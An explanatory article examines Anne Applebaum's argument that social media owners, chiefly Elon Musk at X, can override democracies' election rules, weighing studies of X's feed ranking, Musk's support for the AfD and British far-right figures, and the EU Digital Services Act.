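# Anne Applebaum on Elon Musk, X and tech owners' power over political speech

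## Applebaum, Musk and the change of ownership at X

Anne Applebaum, an American and Polish historian and staff writer at *The Atlantic*, argues that the owners of social media platforms can override democracies' election rules. Many countries cap campaign spending and forbid foreign donations, but she thinks these limits mean little to someone who owns a platform and uses it to take sides. Her main example is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X the following July, and used it in 2024 and 2025 to support the Alternative for Germany and other European parties.

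X is a platform for short public posts. Users choose accounts to follow, but their default feed isn't chronological. A machine-learning system, the feed algorithm, ranks posts by its estimate of how likely each user is to react to them, and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The Alternative for Germany (AfD) began in 2013 as a party of economists opposed to the euro and became a far-right party focused mainly on immigration. It came second in the February 2025 federal election.

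### Applebaum's view of platforms before 2022

Applebaum made her name with histories of Soviet rule. *Gulag* (2003), on the Soviet camps, won a Pulitzer Prize. *Iron Curtain* (2012) describes how communist parties crushed independent institutions in Eastern Europe after 1944, and *Red Famine* (2017) covers the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33. She moved to Warsaw in 1988 as a correspondent for *The Economist* and later became deputy editor of *The Spectator*, a conservative British weekly. She wrote a column for *The Washington Post* for many years before joining *The Atlantic* in 2020. She also ran Arena, a research programme on disinformation and modern propaganda, at the London School of Economics, and took it to Johns Hopkins University in 2019. According to the think tank CEPA, she co-leads a project on the subject there. She has also sat on the advisory panel of the Global Disinformation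 Index, which rates news sites on their risk of spreading falsehoods.

Her husband, Radosław Sikorski, is Poland's foreign minister. He first held the office from 2007 to 2014 and returned to it in December 2023. The marriage is relevant to the later disputes because Musk has publicly insulted Sikorski and some of Applebaum's critics treat her as a party to the quarrel.

Applebaum was criticizing social media long before Musk bought Twitter. In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, announced that he would give away $45 billion. In a column that Gulf News reprinted as *Zuckerberg's $45b and the curse of Facebook*, she advised him to spend it on undoing the damage that Facebook and its rivals had done to democratic debate. In the column she asked him for money and research, though later summaries say she told Facebook to take responsibility for false stories. She argued that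 people who cannot agree on what happened yesterday will give conspiracy theories the same weight as facts, that politicians who lie will then find many supporters online, and that most people will eventually believe nothing. She admitted that nobody knew the cure, but her suggestions included media literacy lessons and independent accuracy ratings for websites.

By 2018 Applebaum wanted social media regulated by law. When Zuckerberg came to Washington to answer for a scandal over users' personal data, her article *Facebook makes the Snowden affair look quaint* called the visit a voluntary, one-off gesture and demanded permanent accountability to American political and regulatory institutions. She explained her reasoning in a February 2019 column, which Jewish World Review reprinted. For a year Facebook had accepted corrections from ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that monitored political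 advertising on the site, and then it stopped. Applebaum took this as evidence that the companies alone decided what data to collect, how to handle political advertising and which posts to censor, while citizens and Congress had no say.

In the same column, Applebaum compared social media with radio, which Hitler and Stalin were among the first to master. Britain responded to radio with the BBC, while the United States relied on licences and libel law. Applebaum wanted similar measures for the internet, beginning with a requirement to tell people when and why they are seeing a political advertisement. She wrote that she was not arguing for censorship, though her opponents later accused her of wanting it.

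Applebaum set out her early position most fully in March 2021, in *How to Put Out Democracy's Dumpster Fire*, an essay for *The Atlantic* written with Peter Pomerantsev, a British writer on propaganda. Applebaum and Pomerantsev (2021) begin with Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and concluded that its democracy rested on habit, because Americans practised making decisions together by running townships and forming associations. They argue that those habits had declined and that people now experienced the world alone, through a personalised screen. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *We Need to Talk*, they contrast a town meeting, which has rules of procedure, with an online conversation run by algorithms designed to hold attention, harvest data and sell advertising. Such algorithms favour the angriest and most divisive speakers.

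Collins (2021) also wanted to regulate the companies but disliked this starting point. *To Rein in Big Tech, Focus on Privacy, Antitrust and Real Harms*, published a week later, placed the essay in a familiar genre of laments about democratic institutions and argued for focusing on narrower, more concrete wrongs. The earlier essay criticized a business model, and its argument would have held whatever the owners' politics, but Musk's purchase added a different problem.

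### What Musk changed

Musk completed the $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. He called himself a free speech absolutist and believed that the old management had suppressed conservative opinion. Its most famous decision was to ban Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Musk has controlled the platform since the purchase, although he sold X to his own artificial intelligence company, xAI, in March 2025 and SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026.

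Musk dismissed about half of the company's roughly 7,500 employees in the first week of November 2022, and in April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. The cuts extended to content moderation, the work of setting and enforcing rules on what people may post. X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had shed 80 per cent of its trust and safety engineers and about half of the moderators it employed directly. Musk restored Trump's account on 19 November 2022, after putting the question to a vote of users. A few days later he announced an amnesty for other suspended accounts, except those that had broken the law or sent spam.

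Musk turned Twitter's blue tick from a mark of identity into a way to buy visibility. Twitter had given the tick free to public figures and organisations whose identity it had checked. Musk sold it for $8 a month, removed the old ticks in April 2023, and ranked subscribers' replies above other people's. On 12 December 2022 the company dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, about a hundred outside groups that had advised it on harassment, child protection and similar matters. Early in 2023 it ended free access to its data. Academics had been able to download up to ten million posts a month for free; the new packages for large users started at about $42,000 a month. The European Union's Digital Services Act had not yet given researchers a legal route to such data.

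The effect of these changes on public debate is much harder to establish. Musk said within weeks that users were seeing less hate speech than before. Daniel Hickey and colleagues, who collected posts while they still could, reported in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 per cent above its earlier level until at least June 2023. Both claims could be true, because Musk was describing how often people saw such posts, while Hickey's team measured how often people wrote them. Only X has the data needed to check Musk's claim. Musk's defenders point to Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and X displays those that raters with differing views find helpful. It began on a small scale under the previous management, and Musk expanded it.

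Opinion does not divide neatly by party either. The conservative writer Andrew Sullivan (2026), in *My Musk Problem And Ours*, is glad to be rid of "woke micro-management" on X, but in the same sentence calls the platform a welter of racial anxiety and loathing.

### Applebaum turns to the owner

Applebaum's first important article about Musk was about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which had carried much of the Ukrainian army's communication since the Russian invasion of February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent six explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, but they failed because they had no connection. Walter Isaacson told the story a year later in his biography of Musk, first writing that Musk had ordered engineers to switch coverage off. Musk replied that there had been no coverage near Crimea and that he had refused a request to switch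 it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Pringle (2023), in *Ukrainian official slams Elon Musk for 'committing evil and encouraging evil'*, reported that Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, was furious.

In "What Russia Got by Scaring Elon Musk", which *The Atlantic* published that September, Applebaum examined Musk's motive. He had spoken to Russian officials and feared that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. Ukraine struck the fleet anyway in later months, and no such response came. Applebaum concluded that Russia had protected its ships by frightening one man. The best case for Musk, which Fazi (2023) relates from the biography, is that he did not want Starlink to be complicit in a major act of war and worried about escalation. A private supplier may reasonably hold that position, but it leaves open why the decision was his to make.

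Musk's control of Starlink became an issue again in October 2026, when the service slowed down along the Ukrainian front for about a week. Musk then said he was behind the restriction, according to PBS News' *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (2026). One of his posts suggested that he feared Russia would shoot down the satellites, as Meduza reported in *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026). His use of this power has also worked against Moscow. In February 2026, SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to deactivate unregistered terminals, which reduced the Russian army's unauthorised use of the service (Kolomychenko, 2026).

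X has a smaller part in *Autocracy, Inc.*, Applebaum's July 2024 book about how dictatorships cooperate, including on propaganda. *The Atlantic* had run an extract as a cover story that May. In *Journalist sounds alarm on dangers of propaganda*, Darcy summarised it as a warning about the information wars that autocrats, and Trump with them, wage to discredit liberalism. Applebaum argues in the extract that protests at home taught autocratic regimes to fear democratic language, so they set out to discredit it abroad. The State of New Jersey has since included the extract in high-school teaching material.

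One of Applebaum's examples is the tale that the United States ran secret biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russian officials promoted it, an anonymous American account spread it on Twitter, and the Fox News host Tucker Carlson and Chinese state media repeated it. This happened in early 2022, before Musk owned the platform, so a foreign ministry's story could reach Americans without him. In the book, Applebaum argues that X amplified extremist and pro-Russian material more strongly after he took over. She did not yet make him the centre of an argument about elections, but his conduct over the following months gave her the material for one.

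### Musk's political interventions

Musk had supported Democrats until 2022, when he told independent voters to choose a Republican Congress. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and interviewed him live on X on 12 August. Musk spent more than $250 million on the campaign, much of it through his political action committee, America PAC. The committee gave $1 million a day to registered voters in swing states who had signed its petition. After Trump won, Musk ran a cost-cutting office for the new administration until May 2025.

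Musk began paying more attention to Britain that same summer. On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and false rumours that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker helped set off riots. Musk posted that "civil war is inevitable" and accused the prime minister, Keir Starmer, of policing white rioters more harshly than other groups. In January 2025 he claimed that Starmer, as England's chief prosecutor, had failed to act against gangs that sexually abused girls, and he called for a new election. Starmer defended his record and said that those spreading lies were not interested in the victims.

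Musk campaigned for the AfD before Germany's February 2025 election, which followed the collapse of the governing coalition in November. On 20 December 2024 he wrote on X that only the AfD could save Germany. Eight days later the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published an article by him explaining why, and its opinion editor resigned in protest. In January he held a live conversation on X with Alice Weidel, the party's candidate for chancellor. On 25 January, two days before the eightieth anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz, he appeared by video at an AfD rally in the eastern city of Halle, where he told the crowd to be proud of German culture and said that the country dwelt too much on past guilt.

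Musk's case for the AfD in the newspaper was largely economic. He wrote that bureaucracy and regulation were stifling Germany and that the AfD would cut both, along with taxes. He thought the country had been foolish to abandon nuclear power. He also wanted controlled borders and feared that Germany would lose its identity. Tesla has a large factory near Berlin, and he argued that this investment entitled him to speak. He answered the charge of extremism by saying that Weidel has a female partner from Sri Lanka, which he thought made any comparison with Hitler absurd. Her choice of partner is better evidence about Weidel than about her party, whose branch in Saxony-Anhalt the state's domestic intelligence service had classed as extremist in 2023.

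Musk has continued to support the AfD. When it won 43.8 per cent in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026, by far the largest share but short of a majority of seats, he congratulated it on X, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Elon Musk gratulerer AfD med valgseier*. The party's candidate there, Ulrich Siegmund, thanked him and suggested that Germany might again be worth investing in. *Beyond AfD* (2026), by the campaign group Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, also lists Marine Le Pen in France, the Spanish party Vox, and the presidents of Argentina and El Salvador among his favourites.

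Musk still gives Britain more attention than any other foreign country. Strasburg, Jeffrey-Wilensky and Colchester (2026), in *Elon Musk Trains His Political Chaos Machine on the U.K*, analysed four and a half years of his posts for *The Wall Street Journal* and found that he had twice posted more than 200 times in a month about British politics and culture wars. The volume varies with the news, with more than 160 posts in June 2026 and a few dozen in July. Borrett, Rees and Suss (2026), in *Elon Musk shifts social media focus from SpaceX to UK far-right politics* for the *Financial Times*, calculated that the subject took up over a third of his activity on X for one week around the start of that June. This was almost three times the share he gave to SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public.

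Much of this benefited Restore Britain, a new far-right party led by the MP Rupert Lowe. One of Lowe's posts drew more than three million views after Musk reposted it. The complaints came from the right as well as the left. Nigel Farage, whose Reform UK competes for the same voters, accused Musk of splitting them. Spencer (2026) made the same argument in *Elon Musk's Threat to the British Right*, published in *The American Conservative*.

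In the United States, Musk became the largest spender of the 2026 midterm elections. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending*, cites a count of $474 million up to mid-October. Musk also campaigned for Republican Senate candidates on social media. In July, he had replied "I have wised up" to a post that attacked universal suffrage and told him to "wise up and abandon classical liberalism". Futrelle (2026), in *Elon Musk's Mortal Threat to Democracy*, interprets this reply as a renunciation of democracy. Four words are limited evidence for that interpretation, although the post Musk was answering gives it some support.

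The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Only 19 of the 106 candidates Musk backed had won by the day after the vote, and he appears to have deleted posts urging people to vote Republican, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Deletes Posts Urging Republican Votes After Democrats Win US Midterms*. Two weeks later he told an interviewer that he was "ideologically quite moderate" and felt "pretty foolish" about the money, as Commander (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says "I'm not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*. He added that the result might have been much worse without it.

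## How a platform owner gains power over an election, and what has been measured

### Ways round the election rules

Applebaum used Musk's conduct to make a general argument in *Can Europe Stop Elon Musk?* (2025), an essay for the March issue of *The Atlantic* that Portside reprinted. She first describes American elections as a "political Las Vegas", where a rich man can give voters million-dollar cheques and donors can use non-profit groups to hide their identities. Other democracies are stricter. Britain limits a party's spending to £54,010 for each candidate, or about £34 million if it contests every seat in Great Britain. Polish courts speed up libel cases before a vote to discourage lying. Many countries publish donors' names, restrict political advertising and require public broadcasters to give all sides equal time.

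Her German example is less apt. She writes that the state funds parties so that politicians need not depend on wealthy donors, but Germany caps neither domestic donations nor campaign spending. Its ban on most large donations from outside the European Union matters more in Musk's case. He could not legally have made a large donation to the AfD, but he could promote it to his followers at no cost to the party.

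Musk's own audience is the simplest channel Applebaum describes. She writes that he has more than 212 million followers, which lets him set the news agenda around the world. He already had over 100 million when he bought the company, so part of his reach comes from his fame. Owning X also gives him control of the feed algorithm, which nobody outside the company can inspect in operation. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, but not the data the code runs on, as Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*.

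Hidden money can influence an election even when the platform's owner takes no side. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge on TikTok. He declared that he had spent nothing. Applebaum cites declassified intelligence documents alleging that someone spent more than $1 million on TikTok content supporting him over 18 months. The constitutional court annulled the round, and she thinks this also damaged Romanian democracy. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax inspectors had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberals, a mainstream governing party whose paid messages ended up helping Georgescu. This makes the case a poor example of simple foreign interference, but it still supports her point about disclosure, because Romanians voted without knowing who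 had paid for what they were watching.

Applebaum's legal explanation is Section 230, the 1996 American law under which platforms are generally not liable as publishers for what their users post. Someone libelled by a user of X can usually sue only that user, but could sue *The Wall Street Journal* for printing the same libel. She argues that Americans have created an information climate that other countries must accept unless they pass laws of their own.

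This part of the argument is overstated. Section 230 binds only American courts, and since 2000 the EU has had its own rule, under which a platform can lose its protection if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up. Section 230 also doesn't protect Musk for posts he writes himself. Applebaum concedes that no law prevented him from interviewing Weidel, so changing Section 230 would not have affected her main example.

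### Murdoch's newspapers and Musk's motive

Press owners have interfered in foreign politics before. The best-known case, which Applebaum discusses, is that of Rupert Murdoch, an Australian with American citizenship who owns several British newspapers. John Major, the Conservative prime minister until 1997, has said that Murdoch threatened that year to withdraw his papers' support unless Major took a more anti-European line. Major refused, *The Sun* endorsed Labour, and Major lost the election. Murdoch has said that he never asked a prime minister for anything.

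Applebaum finds the episode almost quaint. *The Sun* sold four million copies a day at its height, and British libel law and limits on media ownership applied to Murdoch's papers. After his journalists faced accusations of phone hacking and bribery, he closed one of his tabloids and had to testify before a public inquiry.

She is right that British law constrained Murdoch more tightly, but her comparison of audience size is misleading. *The Sun* reached a large part of an electorate of about 44 million, whereas most of Musk's followers cannot vote in any given European country. Newspapers also moved votes. In 2009 the political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz compared readers of papers that switched to Labour in 1997 with similar people who didn't read them, and estimated that the switch had persuaded between 10 and 25 per cent of those readers to vote Labour. Nobody has found an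 effect of that size for X.

Applebaum relies on Robert Habeck, then Germany's vice-chancellor and a leader of the Greens, to explain Musk's motive. In his New Year's address, Habeck called Musk's political activity on X "logical and systematic". He said Musk was strengthening those who weaken Europe, because a weak Europe suits people who see regulation as an improper limit on their power. Applebaum applies this explanation to a group of American tech oligarchs, her term for owners who turn wealth and control of platforms into political power. She thinks only the EU is large enough to make their companies change.

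The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The European Commission was investigating X at the time, and Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that he was optimistic that Trump would stop the EU from enforcing its antitrust law. But Habeck was competing with the AfD for votes, and Musk also had an openly stated political aim, posting that same month, "From MAGA to MEGA: Make Europe Great Again!" (Stetler 2025, *Elon Musk Does Europe*). He might have supported the AfD even if the EU had left his companies alone. The motive also doesn't explain his interest in Britain, which has left the EU.

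### The interview with Alice Weidel

Musk's live conversation with Weidel on 9 January 2025 is Applebaum's main example of what an owner can do. Six weeks before a national election, he gave one candidate a huge audience and did not offer the same to any of her rivals. According to Applebaum, the interview drew 45 million views in 24 hours, "far beyond the reach of any German public or private media".

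That comparison fails because X's view count does not measure how many people listened. X adds a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post, even if the user doesn't play the attached recording, and it can count the same person several times. Roughly 200,000 users logged on to listen live, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk's latest foray into politics* (2025), and DW reported that this audience shrank when the talk began to drift towards the end. A month later, about 12 million people watched the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, debate his conservative challenger, Friedrich Merz, on public television.

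Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and critic of the technology industry, told DW (2025) that the talk was "underwhelming" and that fears of a major impact would probably prove unfounded. The talk may have had more influence than the size of its live audience suggests, though, because journalists across Germany covered it, and their reports could reach voters who never open X and expose them to Weidel. *Flood the Zone with Shit*, an analysis by the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, links the AfD's high media visibility during the campaign to Musk's support.

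Applebaum also counts the claim that Weidel was the "leading" candidate among the interview's glaringly false statements. On party support, she is right. The Bertelsmann Foundation reports that the AfD stood at 22 per cent around that time, a distant second to the Christian Democrats. Prama and colleagues put the gap at about eight points.

Weidel did better on a different question. *‘Utterly terrifying’ poll reveals Elon Musk effect pushing far-right AfD closer* (Maddox, 2025) reported a poll that made her the favourite to become chancellor. But the poll appeared three weeks after the interview, and Germany's parliament elects the chancellor, where the other parties had ruled out governing with the AfD. Language may also have caused some confusion, since Weidel was the AfD's *Spitzenkandidat*, or lead candidate, which is the German term for the person who heads a party's campaign. Most foreign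 listeners would still have thought she was ahead.

### What the feed shows people

Musk has probably changed the platform's ranking of posts for his own benefit at least once. In February 2023, his post about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one by President Biden. He reportedly had about 80 engineers work on boosting his posts, then published a picture that seemed to confirm it. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers who recount the episode, looked for signs that he had done the same after endorsing Trump in July 2024.

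Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's account and with other prominent political accounts on both sides, including those of Donald Trump Jr. and Kamala Harris, from January to late October 2024. After Musk endorsed Trump, views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent and reposts of them by 238 per cent. For the other accounts, the increases were 57 and 152 per cent. Musk's reach grew unusually fast, but he had entered the campaign on the day a gunman shot at Trump, which would have drawn attention under any ranking. Graham and Andrejevic say that without access to X's systems, they cannot know whether the company changed the algorithm.

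Prama and colleagues tested X's German feed in January 2025 with two artificial accounts that followed 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. Every half hour for four weeks, they saved the first 35 posts in the feed. AfD members wrote 15.2 per cent of the posts by German politicians that month but 37.9 per cent of those that the feed displayed. The Greens wrote 23.3 per cent of the posts but only 5.2 per cent of those displayed, and the Social Democrats wrote 12.5 per cent but only 1 per cent of those displayed. Musk's account appeared more often than any other, although the artificial accounts did not follow him.

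Popularity accounts for some of this, because the average AfD post drew more likes and reposts. After allowing for engagement, the researchers still found about one extra appearance per AfD post for each user. But the excess was almost four for the BSW, a left-wing populist party, and slightly above the AfD's for the CSU, the mainstream Bavarian conservatives. Musk had campaigned for neither, so this pattern doesn't look like the result of an order to help the AfD. The calculation is also rough, since it explains only 7 per cent of the variation in how often posts appeared.

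Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) describes a test that the campaign group Global Witness published three days before the election. Investigators set up new accounts on wiped devices, followed only the four largest parties and their leaders, read five posts from each, and then recorded what the platforms recommended. On X, 64 per cent of the party-political content favoured the AfD. On TikTok, which Musk doesn't own, the figure was 78 per cent. Instagram leaned to the right less strongly, and 96 per cent of what it showed came from accounts the investigators followed.

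A larger test by the University of Potsdam had similar results. *Democracy in the feed?* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) summarises what it found using 268 artificial profiles of people in their early twenties on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X in the month before the vote. The AfD was the most visible party on X, although it posted about as much as the others. On TikTok it produced 21.5 per cent of the parties' videos but received 37.4 per cent of the recommendations. The Left party did even better relative to its output, with about 10 per cent of the videos and 28 per cent of the recommendations. Both parties post mostly in a negative and critical tone, and the ranking may favour this, but the Potsdam team could not establish that it does.

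A party's visibility on a platform also depends on how much users post about it and how much others want to see those posts. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports on an analysis of nearly 48,000 TikTok videos from February 2025, which found that ordinary users did more than the party itself to make the AfD so visible there. If the AfD was at least as prominent on a Chinese-owned app as on X, its prominence on X is not enough to show that Musk arranged it.

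Musk's personal effect is easier to isolate. For *The Musk Effect* (2025), the Atlantic Council's digital research lab (DFRLab) and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch analysed a year of posts by German politicians. Views of AfD politicians' posts rose more than eightfold between the week of 9 December and the week of 23 December, while the number of posts fell by over 40 per cent. Almost all the increase went to Weidel. Her announcement of the interview received more than 24 million views, compared with 2.2 million for Merz's most-viewed post over the same period. When the researchers excluded her account from the analysis, the AfD's dominance on X disappeared.

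Many of these new admirers could not vote in Germany. Before the campaign, German-language accounts made 80 per cent of the reposts of the AfD's top posts that the researchers examined, and English-language accounts made 8 per cent. During the campaign, the German share fell to just under 20 per cent and the English share rose to almost 40. The researchers concluded that Musk had used his own following to promote the party, and they found no evidence that he had systematically manipulated the algorithm. However, they relied on public engagement figures, which might not show small changes in ranking.

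The researchers did find one suspicious act of moderation. In Germany, X hid a popular post that showed Musk's raised-arm gesture projected onto the Tesla factory near Berlin, with a label citing local law. But X had left up other copies of the image, and when the researchers reported one, X told them it was legal. X did not notify the activists who wrote the hidden post. One post proves little about the election, but this one concerned X's owner, and X did not answer questions about it.

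Prospect reported a similar finding from Britain, where Sky News and the Oxford Internet Institute found in 2025 that X's feed gave Rupert Lowe, then Musk's new favourite among British politicians, far more exposure than others who posted more and had more followers. New accounts received nearly twice as much right-wing political content as content from other viewpoints, according to The New World. These are again measurements of exposure, and they don't show whether the cause was Musk's reposts, his followers' enthusiasm or a deliberate change to the ranking.

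### Whether the feed changes opinions

The best evidence that X can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment in the United States published in *Nature*. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to come from the kind of people who choose each feed.

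Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change.

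Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing after it is switched off. They also found that the algorithm showed posts by news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did. The main result comes from only about 1,200 people, because just a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. These people may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

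The experiment does not show that Musk designed the feed to have this effect. It took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. A system built to hold attention could favour conservative posts without anyone intending it. Applebaum's concern would still apply, because a private owner would still have enormous influence on opinion.

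In *Buying Followers*, Serlin and Yorgason (2026) studied how Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 affected users' political opinions. They used Pew Research Center surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions before and after the purchase, with over 8,000 respondents and 145 questions. They compared the change in opinion among people who had used Twitter daily in 2021 with the change among everyone else. The daily users moved to the right by about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. The lowest estimate is about a third of the usual gap in opinion between men and women. The shift is also similar in size to the one other researchers found, in the opposite direction, when they paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN.

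The shift partly matched Musk's opinions. Users became more conservative on race, economic fairness and Ukraine, but not on climate change, where Musk is less conservative. Serlin and Yorgason found no effect on attitudes to immigration, one of his main themes and the AfD's central issue. Users also did not move towards the Republican Party overall. Republicans became more loyal to it, while many liberals left the platform, which Serlin and Yorgason see as an important limit on an owner's power. They measured the combined effect of everything that changed under Musk, including restored accounts and new conservative users, so they cannot tell how much the algorithm contributed.

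### The AfD's result

Nobody has run a comparable study of German voters, so the remaining evidence is the polls. In most polls before Musk's first endorsement on 20 December 2024, the AfD had between 18 and 20 per cent. It won 20.8 per cent in the election on 23 February. That was double its 2021 result, but Fortune (2025) noted that it was no better than forecasters had expected when the early election was called.

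Even the small rise is hard to credit to Musk, because other events could each have helped an anti-immigration party. On the evening of his first post, a Saudi-born doctor drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg and killed six people. In January an Afghan asylum seeker stabbed two people to death in Aschaffenburg, and Merz then passed a motion on migration with the AfD's votes. Musk's support could have had a slower effect, since the AfD has grown further, but the fact that its candidate thanked him after the Saxony-Anhalt election is not evidence that his support won votes.

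The result counts against the view that Musk can win an election for a party he backs. But Applebaum's complaint is partly about fairness, and a party that breaks a spending limit has still broken it even if the money wins no votes. On that view, the lack of a visible effect in Germany is reassuring about that one election but doesn't justify Germany's election rules.

### The charge of double standards

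Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, gave the best-known defence of Musk on the day of the Weidel interview. She asked whether his critics objected to his wealth and influence or to his not being left-wing. She said the real interference came from people who finance parties and associations abroad, and named George Soros, the investor who funds liberal causes. Meloni was not neutral, as she is a friend of Musk's and her government was then discussing a contract with SpaceX. The Objective's *Europe's challenge* (2025) made the related complaint that European leaders were using Musk's exaggerations and his control of the algorithm as an excuse to avoid the problems he was pointing out, such as immigration and insecurity.

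Some of Musk's critics may well deserve this criticism, but Applebaum has a fairly good answer. She writes that TikTok and Meta threaten the integrity of elections as much as X does. She says Meta's promises were empty even before January 2025, when Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States and pleased Trump's supporters. She has made similar complaints about Facebook since 2015, when Zuckerberg was popular with liberals. Murdoch's *Sun* backed Labour in the election she describes, and she doesn't excuse it for that.

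Her examples are still one-sided. The politicians who benefit from platforms in her essay are nearly all on the nationalist right, and she says nothing about the decisions that made conservatives distrust the old Twitter. In October 2020, three weeks before a presidential election, it blocked links to a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son, which its chief executive later called a mistake. When it banned Trump the following January, Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, objected through her spokesman that lawmakers, not platform managers, should set the limits of free speech. Applebaum's principle covers both decisions, and her case against Musk would be harder to dismiss as partisan if she had included them.

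## Applebaum's remedy: transparency and enforcement

### What she asks for

Applebaum's proposals take up only a small part of the essay that Portside reprinted. She wants democracies to make platforms reveal how their algorithms and the online advertising market work. She wants users to have more control over what they see and more information about what they don't see. She also wants researchers to have access to platform data and governments to enforce their existing campaign-funding laws.

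Applebaum complains that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is promoting or suppressing a point of view, or who is paying to spread false stories. She does not propose that platforms remove more content. She describes European laws that fine platforms for hosting hate speech as controversial and hard to enforce, and adds that illegal speech "is not necessarily the central problem". An adviser to the European Commission, who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals, told her that the aim was to make everyone's voice equal. That goes much further than transparency, and disclosure alone could not achieve it.

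Applebaum thinks the EU already has a suitable law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). She says its main purpose is to open up the platforms rather than to punish them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA dates from October 2022 and covers all online platforms, but its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X reported about 95 million in April 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises platforms of that size itself.

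Several articles of the law match Applebaum's requests. Article 27 makes platforms explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in choosing what users see, and why. A company can do this in general terms without publishing its code, so the explanation would probably not reveal a temporary boost for the owner's posts. Article 38 makes the largest platforms offer a version of each feed that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This gives users some control, but the American experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that the option may come too late for people who have already used the algorithm, because they keep following the accounts it led them to.

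Article 39 requires a public, searchable archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. Each entry must stay in the archive for a year after the advertisement last ran. The archive would answer part of Applebaum's question about who pays, but it would not show undeclared payments made directly to influencers, which were one of the problems in Romania.

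Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Those who meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests, can ask a platform for data that is already public. Vetted researchers, whom a national regulator must approve, can also obtain internal data to study risks to society. This second route opened only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. It matters more to Applebaum's argument because internal data could show whether X had changed its ranking to favour a party, which DFRLab could not rule out from public data.

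Beyond disclosure, Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess every year the "systemic risks" their services create, including harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those steps can include changing the algorithm. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking any of these rules.

The law doesn't stop an owner from interviewing a candidate, and the Commission said so before the German election. In a letter reported by the German news agency dpa, it said Musk was exercising his right to express an opinion when he posted in support of the AfD. Oman Observer's *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration* reported that the Commission also accepted that he could hold live streams with politicians, but was checking whether X's algorithms boosted one narrative and hid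 others.

Proof of a boost would not be enough to establish a breach of the DSA, because the law doesn't require platforms to treat parties equally. The Commission would also have to show that the boost endangered the election and that X had failed to reduce the danger. A rule giving rival candidates equal time would address Applebaum's main example more directly. She praises such rules for public broadcasters but doesn't propose one for platforms.

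### Was the interview a party donation?

Germany's ban on large foreign donations offered another way to deal with the interview, because a donation can be a free service. The administration of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, which polices party finance, began examining the interview as a possible illegal donation within a day or so, according to Espreso's *German Bundestag probes Elon Musk’s conversation with AfD’s Alice Weidel* (2025).

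Eschmann (2025), in *Bundestagswahlkampf 2025*, a paper for the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that Musk's interview with Weidel on X was a donation to the AfD. Advertising counts as a donation if it is useful to the party, calls on people to vote for it and is something a party could normally buy. Musk plainly urged people to vote for the AfD, and selling reach is X's core business. Weidel gained 170,000 followers on the day of the interview. A recent reform also closed a loophole, so advertising can now count as a donation even if the party did not help to arrange it. During the same campaign, an Austrian commissioned posters for the AfD worth €2.35 million, and their value counted as a donation although he had ordered them himself.

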